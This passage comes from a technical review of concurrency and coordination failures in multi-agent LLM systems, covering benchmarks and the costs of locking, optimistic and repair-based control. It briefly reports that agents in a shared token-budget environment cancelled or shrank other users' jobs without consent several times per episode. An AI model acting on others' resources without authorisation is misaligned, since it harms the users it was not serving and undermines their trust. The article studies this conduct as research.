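The benchmark compares several arrangements. In the serial one, a specialist starts only after the code it depends on is in place. In the asynchronous one, the same specialists start together from the same version of the project and can't see one another's unfinished changes. Both divide the work identically, so comparing their results nearly isolates the effect of timing. Two other arrangements add a manager to the asynchronous specialists. In one, the manager only gives feedback and coordinates merging, while in the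 other it can also make limited repairs.

Zhang and colleagues mostly compare each arrangement with a single agent, which makes the effect of timing harder to see because a team also divides the work. With Qwen3.6-27B, asynchronous specialists satisfied a share of dependencies 14.9 percentage points lower than a single agent did, while a team whose manager could make repairs satisfied a share 26.3 points higher. No arrangement helped every model.

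Ordinary tests often missed broken dependencies, so a developer who relied on the overall test score would have accepted programs whose parts did not fit together. Teams whose manager could not edit code passed an average of 48.0 per cent of tests but satisfied only 18.8 per cent of dependencies. In 32 of 190 runs, the program passed at least 80 per cent of its tests with fewer than half its dependencies working, and in 26 of those runs none worked.

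Three generations of the Qwen model, all of the same nominal size, show how dependency scores changed as the model improved.

| Model | Tests passed, single agent (%) | Dependencies satisfied, single agent (%) | Dependencies satisfied, team with a repairing manager (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.1 | 12.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.4 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.6 | 77.2 | 64.9 |

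From Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8, a single agent's dependency score more than doubled, while the team's barely changed. The newest model did better alone than in a team, although the two earlier models did worse alone. One would expect this if the team's remaining failures came from changes its members could not see, since a better model can't prevent those failures by reasoning more carefully.

Other explanations fit the table equally well. The manager may have merged the code badly, or a few tasks may have dependencies that are hard to satisfy under any arrangement. The benchmark is small, so the team's gain of 1.7 points is about one dependency. The team improved by more than 31 points between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, so capability clearly helped at that stage.

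Single agents also break dependencies, so a broken dependency is not always a concurrency fault. Working alone, Qwen3.5 left almost nine in ten dependencies unsatisfied. ADPR measures whether the parts fit together, and they can fail to fit because two agents overlapped or because one agent wrote them badly.

### One agent per user

In the studies above, the agents had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gave each agent a different user to serve. They built four environments:

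- researchers' agents share a budget of computing tokens that is too small for all their jobs
- programmers' agents share a queue for merging code before a release
- patients' agents compete for appointments at a fully booked clinic
- personal assistants arrange a group meal, reservation or trip

The group compared teams of agents that could message each other against a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. The table shows the results for two models in three of the environments. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a percentage of the value of the best possible plan. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move.

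| Environment | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| token budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| merge queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the fourth environment, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did. The group is releasing 74 of its 77 scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, which leaves out the merge queue.

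Unlike a team, a coordinator has every user's request in one context and can weigh the requests against each other, and no other agent acts while it is thinking. The gaps in the table therefore reflect conflicting goals and poor communication as well as ordering faults. The group's further tests help separate these causes.

### Orders placed before a message was read

The clearest ordering fault occurred in the group orders. Any agent could check out the shared cart, and messages from other agents stayed out of the recipient's context until the software next added them. The request reached the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 per cent of episodes, depending on the model, but was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47 to 67 per cent. The order met the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the request was in context at checkout, compared with 19 to 36 per cent when it was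 not.

This is a stale read, because a mailbox is shared state and the agent was acting on an old version of it. Paliskara and colleagues tested a remedy by rerunning failed episodes. In one version, the server blocked checkout while the ordering agent had unread messages.

| Rerun of failed episodes | Opus 5 kept the request (%) | Sonnet 5 kept the request (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no change | 45.5 | 30.3 |
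| only a lead agent can check out | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| no checkout with unread messages | 73.1 | 62.3 |

The first row is the baseline, and it shows that many failed episodes would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Compared with that baseline, the block prevented about half of the failures that would otherwise have recurred. Letting only one agent check out made no real difference, presumably because that agent can still order before reading its messages.

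The group also tried written rules against checking out early or overriding other users' choices. The rules improved the results, but the teams stayed well below the coordinator. Enforcement looks more promising than instruction here, but the group tested the rules separately from the reruns, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

Even with the block and the request in context, agents failed to honor the request in 32 to 44 per cent of episodes. Teams made at least one edit that violated it in 65 to 77 per cent of episodes, though some of these edits may have come from agents that had not yet read the message.

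### Conflicting goals and weak communication

In the merge queue, teams put the more valuable of any two merged changes first only 19 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the coordinator. The changes entered the repository one at a time, which is already a serial order, so a method that guarantees serializability would have accepted them in any order. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents the release manager's priorities and had a lead agent announce which change to drop, the teams reached 97 per cent of the best possible value.

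Nobody set priorities for the token budget either. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so for the group it was not a mistake. Locks could have protected the jobs, but someone would still have had to decide whose jobs deserved the tokens.

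In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. In one set of scenarios, a patient's details arrived over several calls. For 57 per cent of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact by its last action. Many agents offered a later date rather than move a routine appointment. The team's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent, when agents were instructed to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. If a change of instructions removes a failure without changing when anyone acts, a race probably didn't cause it.

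In the episodes that both kinds of team ran, Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without direct messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent). The teams without direct messages still shared a calendar and patient notes, which they could use to coordinate.

*Worse Together* is good evidence that separate agents can serve a group badly. But only the unread messages clearly involve agents acting on out-of-date information, so only part of the loss supports the case for concurrency control.

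### Where capability helps

A better model helps most when the evidence of a conflict is already in its context. In LIMBO, frontier models created far fewer duplicates than weaker ones when a lookup could show what had happened, but they often failed when the original request was still in progress. CoAgent's agents should also misjudge fewer notices with a better model, since the inexpensive model in that test had all the information it needed.

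Missing evidence is harder to overcome, but it depends partly on the model's behavior. An agent can read its messages before ordering, ask another agent what it plans to do, or wait. Models could learn these habits, and the block on checkout forces one of them. In the canary case, however, checking again would not have helped agent B.

The evidence does not yet show how many conflicts a capable model would still miss, because no study above improved the model while keeping the timing of the agents' actions the same.

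### Varying only the interleaving

A better experiment would use the same agents, tasks, instructions and tools throughout, and change only the order in which the tool calls take effect. The software between the agents and the shared system could do this by holding each call until its turn in a schedule. Each pair of tasks would need four schedules:

1. A finishes before B starts.
2. B finishes before A starts.
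3. The agents overlap, and both read before either writes, so each changes something the other has already read.
4. The agents overlap for just as long, but their reads and writes fall in an order that creates no cycle in the precedence graph.

The agents would have to receive the same messages about each other's goals in every schedule. Otherwise, agents that take turns might do better only because they communicate more.

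Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the success rates. If the agents have incompatible goals or cannot do the work, they will also fail when they take turns, so *p*₁ and *p*₂ will be low. If working alongside another agent is distracting in itself, *p*₄ will be lower than both. *p*₄ − *p*₃ measures the harm from interleaving. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model would show whether this difference shrinks or only the overall success rate rises.

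Because a model's results vary from run to run, the experiment would need about 360 runs of each schedule to detect a fall in success from 70 to 60 per cent, at the usual 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance level.

Existing studies use parts of this design. Khan's test of ToolNode was similar but used a single agent, changing only the tools' delays. Mediratta and colleagues compared agents that took turns with agents that worked in parallel, but the parallel agents had separate copies, so the comparison changed both the timing and the need to merge. AsynCodeBench's asynchronous arrangement also changes both.

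The experiment would measure how much harm an overlap does, but not how often overlaps happen. Its results would have to be combined with logs from real deployments, which supply that frequency, the first of the three probabilities.

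## What coordination costs

The overhead of preventing conflicts also depends on how often they occur. If waiting for locks or repeating rejected work takes more time than parallel work saves, running the agents one after another is simpler and faster. Lyu and colleagues found that the two classical methods lost almost all of the gain from parallel work, but Khan found that prevention can add almost no overhead.

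### A simple model of retries and repairs

A simple model, which is an illustration and not a measurement, shows how both findings can be right. Suppose an agent works without locks, and each attempt fails its version check with independent probability *p*. The agent always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of attempts is

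1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

Now suppose the agent keeps its work after a conflict and redoes only a fraction *f* of it, and that nothing interrupts the repair. The expected cost, counting one full attempt as 1, is

1 + *pf*.

The table assumes that a repair redoes a tenth of the work (*f* = 0.1).

| Chance of a conflict, *p* | Cost of starting again | Cost of repairing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.35 | 1.026 |
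| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.05 |

The first value of *p* is the earlier estimate for a three-minute window, with another agent making one relevant change every ten minutes. At *p* = 0.5, an agent that starts over takes twice as long on average. For two tasks of equal length, that cancels the time saved by running them in parallel.

Locks make agents wait, but waiting uses no extra tokens because a waiting agent generates no text. Suppose agents A and B start ten-minute tasks together, and A locks a file until it finishes. If B needs the file immediately, B finishes after 20 minutes, the same as running the tasks in turn. If B needs it only halfway through, B works for five minutes, waits for five and finishes after 15. A deadlock does use extra tokens, because one agent has to start again.

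### Five methods on conflicting tasks

Lyu and colleagues compared five methods on the same ten pairs of conflicting tasks they had used to test how agents judge notices, running each method ten times on each pair. They took five tasks from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and wrote a conflicting partner for each because the original tasks never competed for the same objects. They counted a run as correct if its final state matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

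| Method | Correct results | Speed (serial = 1) | Tokens (serial = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one agent after the other | the reference | 1 | 1 |
| no coordination | 13% | about 1.5 | about 1 |
| 2PL | far above 13% | 1.04 | substantially more |
| OCC | far above 13% | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| MTPO | about 5 points below serial | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Even without coordination, the pairs ran only about 1.5 times as fast as in series, because each pair took as long as its slower task. MTPO, which notifies agents of conflicts in a fixed rank order, kept most of that speedup. 2PL kept almost none of it and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run. Agents took many read locks at the start by reading widely, so they deadlocked as soon as each needed to write something the other had read. OCC averaged 0.95 aborts per run and was slower than running the tasks in series, and on its worst pair it used 2.33 times as many tokens.

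This comparison puts the classical methods at a disadvantage because agents that 2PL or OCC aborted redid their tasks from scratch, and 2PL also cleared their contexts. With a version check, an agent can instead learn what has changed and continue with its reasoning intact, as in STORM. The experiment shows that complete restarts cause a lot of repeated work when conflicts are frequent, but it did not test a version check with good feedback.

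### The canary case under each method

The group also timed the canary deployment, in which agent A repairs three deployments while agent B copies the image of one of them.

| Method | Seconds | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| one agent after the other | 50.2 | correct |
| no coordination | 31.8 | wrong |
| 2PL | 53.1 | correct |
| OCC | 63.7 | correct |
| MTPO | 32.8 | correct |

Under 2PL, A's read lock on the list of deployments prevented B from creating the canary, while B's read lock on `geo` prevented A from repairing it. A and B deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The software aborted B, which allowed A to make its repairs. B then restarted, but its first read had to wait until A finished. B spent about 21 seconds suspended and lost all its earlier work.

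Under OCC, neither agent waited. But B had started by surveying the whole cluster, so all three of A's repairs changed something B had read. A committed first, so B failed its check and discarded about 32 seconds of work. B could not tell from the abort which part of its work was affected, so it redid everything, which took about 29 seconds.

Under MTPO, B repaired the canary after receiving a notice instead of starting again. The run took one second longer than the uncoordinated run and used 1.2 times as many tokens as serial execution. Each published time comes from a single run, so the three-second difference between 2PL and serial execution may be due to chance.

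### Khan's lower figures

Khan measured costs under no protection, locking, and serializable snapshot isolation, using the planning, triage and editing workloads from the stale-generation tests. Serializable snapshot isolation is a form of optimistic control that checks what a transaction has read as well as what it writes.

In 900 sessions each with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, snapshot isolation on every workload cost about the same as running without protection. Locking was expensive only for triage, where several agents depended on one another's results. It raised the average cost of a triage session from 0.32 to 0.52 cents with GPT-4o and from 1.24 to 2.77 cents with Claude. Khan reports that locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as running without protection for GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much for Claude.

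Another study of 270 GPT-4o sessions used the same random seeds under each method, which makes small differences easier to detect. Snapshot isolation used about 8 per cent more tokens on the planning tasks. Any effect of either method on running time was too small to distinguish from normal variation in the model's response times.

This overhead is low partly because of how Khan set up the tests. Stale reads hardly ever occurred in the planning tasks. In the study that produced the 8 per cent figure, the software aborted commits at random, at a rate of 5 per cent for snapshot isolation, so the figure measures the overhead of an assumed abort rate. In the larger study's editing sessions, both methods added almost no overhead but dropped the reviewer's change every time.

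Khan's third test is more informative because it varied the amount of contention. In 155 pairs of sessions with GPT-4o mini, between 2 and 16 agents competed for one item, or eight agents competed for between 2 and 32 items. Abort rates ranged from 9 to 93 per cent, and the extra tokens under snapshot isolation followed a straight line:

overhead = 0.1% + 108% × abort rate.

Each abort thus wasted about one generation by the model. The line has the same form as the repair formula, 1 + *pf*, with *f* = 1.08, as if each aborted operation were redone once in full. The formula for repeated independent failures does not fit, because it would predict about 14 attempts at a failure rate of 93 per cent. Khan's abort rate therefore seems to count aborts per operation, not per attempt.

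### Why the results differ

Contention explains much of the gap between CoAgent's 83 per cent overhead and Khan's 8 per cent. CoAgent averaged 0.95 aborts per run, and each run contained two tasks, so it averaged about 0.48 aborts per task. At that rate, Khan's line predicts an overhead of about 51 per cent.

The amount of work at risk may explain the rest. Khan's agents read a few named items, and an abort discarded one generation. CoAgent's agents surveyed whole systems, which made conflicts more likely, and an abort discarded a task of many steps.

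The two papers also use different baselines. Khan compares protected agents with unprotected ones, whereas Lyu and colleagues compare everything with serial execution. CoAgent's 2PL runs took about 1.4 times as long as uncoordinated runs, and its OCC runs about 1.6 times as long. Khan's agents mostly spoke in turn, so they had little speedup from parallelism to lose.

The number of agents seems to matter mainly because it changes the abort rate. In Khan's contention test, adding agents and reducing the number of items moved the results along the same line. CoAgent's test had two agents, and Khan's main sessions had two or three.

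### Waiting and bookkeeping in Atomix

Mohammadi and colleagues used simulated retail orders to compare Atomix with a lock that covers an agent's whole workflow. When four agents worked on the same order, they waited an average of 112 milliseconds with the lock and had no wait with Atomix. Even when the agents worked on different orders, the lock added a delay of 45 milliseconds with four agents and 105 with eight.

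Optimistic control didn't make agents wait either, but it rejected some of their changes. With a real model planning each change, it rejected three changes per run with four agents and seven with eight, so only one agent's change got through in each run. Atomix had no rejections because it aborts a stale transaction and retries it. The comparison omits how many tokens those retries would use, so conflicts may still use extra tokens even when no agent waits.

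The gain from locking resources separately shrinks as the agents' work overlaps more. In another simulation, Atomix completed 5.1 transactions per time step when agents used different resources, 3.2 when half of the resources overlapped, and 1.7 when all of them did. With a single lock for everything, the rate was 1.0 in all three cases.

A single lock also scales badly. When agents worked on separate orders, the average wait rose from 0.56 seconds with 16 agents to 2.37 seconds with 64, although each agent planned for only 50 milliseconds. If *n* agents queue for a lock and each holds it for *h* seconds, the average wait is (*n* − 1)*h*/2. If 64 agents each hold the lock while thinking for 30 seconds, the average wait is almost 16 minutes.

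The bookkeeping itself takes very little time. Atomix added about 7 microseconds to each step, less than 0.02 per cent of the time a fast tool call takes (50 milliseconds). Tasks without injected faults took 164 seconds with Atomix and 171 seconds without it, a difference that is probably noise.

Developers also have to write code that describes their tools to the software. Atomix needed an average of 17 lines per tool, while the two other methods that held back every invalid email needed about 30 and 50.

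### Conflicts that need no repair

A version check can reject an action because of a change that has no bearing on it. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £100. The refund is still valid if someone corrects the customer's name or lowers the limit to £90, but not if someone lowers the limit to £50 or another worker issues the refund first. All four changes are version conflicts, but only the last two are decision conflicts, which invalidate the reason for the action. The paper's system, ATR, records the conditions that justify an action and rechecks only those that a change affects.

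Zheng and colleagues measured how often different checks block safe writes. They made harmless changes to a PostgreSQL database just before an agent's write, 1,600 times for each check. A check on the record's version blocked 80 per cent of the writes, and a check for any change in the database blocked all of them. A check on the conditions for the action, such as whether a data snapshot had passed validation, blocked none. All three checks prevented every unsafe write that the declared conditions covered.

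The condition check depends on a complete list of conditions. The group also tested five hazards that the list did not cover, and the check missed all of them. A developer who chooses this check avoids unnecessary retries but risks leaving a condition off the list.

Ignoring harmless changes can greatly reduce the number of attempts. In the earlier model of random changes, *p* = 1 − e^(−*rT*), where *r* is the rate of changes and *T* is the length of the task, so the expected number of attempts, 1/(1 − *p*), is e^(*rT*). If half the changes are harmless and the check ignores them, *r* halves and the expected number of attempts falls to its square root, for example from 2 to about 1.4.

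### Longer tasks, larger teams and natural conflicts

The same formula shows why results from short tasks may not apply to long ones. With one relevant change every ten minutes, a three-minute task needs 1.35 attempts on average, but an hour-long task needs e⁶, or about 400. If an agent instead repaired a tenth of its work after each of the six expected changes, it would do about 1.6 times the original work. In practice, a developer would split the hour-long task into shorter transactions, but would then lose the guarantee that the whole task behaves as one unit.

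No controlled experiment has tested this prediction. CoAgent's canary tasks took less than a minute and used only two agents at a time. Khan's contention test had up to 16 agents, but it estimated running times from how long individual model calls took. Atomix's largest test had 64 agents, but they planned for only a twentieth of a second. The evidence on large teams over long periods comes mostly from companies' accounts, such as Lin's report that locks at Cursor slowed twenty agents to the pace of two or three. Cursor did not try several methods on the same project.

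The conflict rates in the experiments were also design choices, and natural rates could be much lower. Khan searched 600 recorded sessions from the MAST collection for stale generation and found none, although few of the sessions had the kind of shared state it requires. In tests modelled on public framework examples, stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 sessions without one.

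In *S-Bus*, teams of four or eight agents worked on real software bugs and had no commits rejected in 75 runs, but they used nearly one token on coordination for every five on the work itself. Coordination can therefore use extra tokens even when no conflict occurs, though the test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model.

### Measuring a particular workload

Yang and colleagues propose judging a method's efficiency by how long it takes, how much the agents actually work in parallel, and how often they abort or retry. To choose between restarting and repairing, a developer also needs to know how much of the work a conflict invalidates.

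The most useful measurements would therefore be *p*, the share of tasks in the workload that have a decision conflict, and *f*, the fraction of work each conflict makes the agent redo. Using the same version logs that help find races, the developer could count the tasks a version check would have rejected and estimate roughly how long agents would have waited for locks. The logs don't contain *f*, so the developer would also have to give agents a sample of the real conflicts and record how much work they redo.

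If *p* is 2 per cent, restarting adds only about 2 per cent to the work, and a simple version check is enough. If *p* is 50 per cent and *f* is a tenth, restarting doubles the work while repair adds 5 per cent, so the complexity of a method like MTPO could be worthwhile. If *f* is close to 1, repair has little advantage, and it may be better to run the tasks one at a time.

A final test would run the same tasks, arriving at their usual times, under serial execution and the most promising alternatives. It should compare the time and tokens used per correct result, because a run can use little of either and still be wrong. CoAgent's uncoordinated runs used about as many tokens as serial ones, but 13 per cent were correct, so each correct result took nearly eight runs on average.
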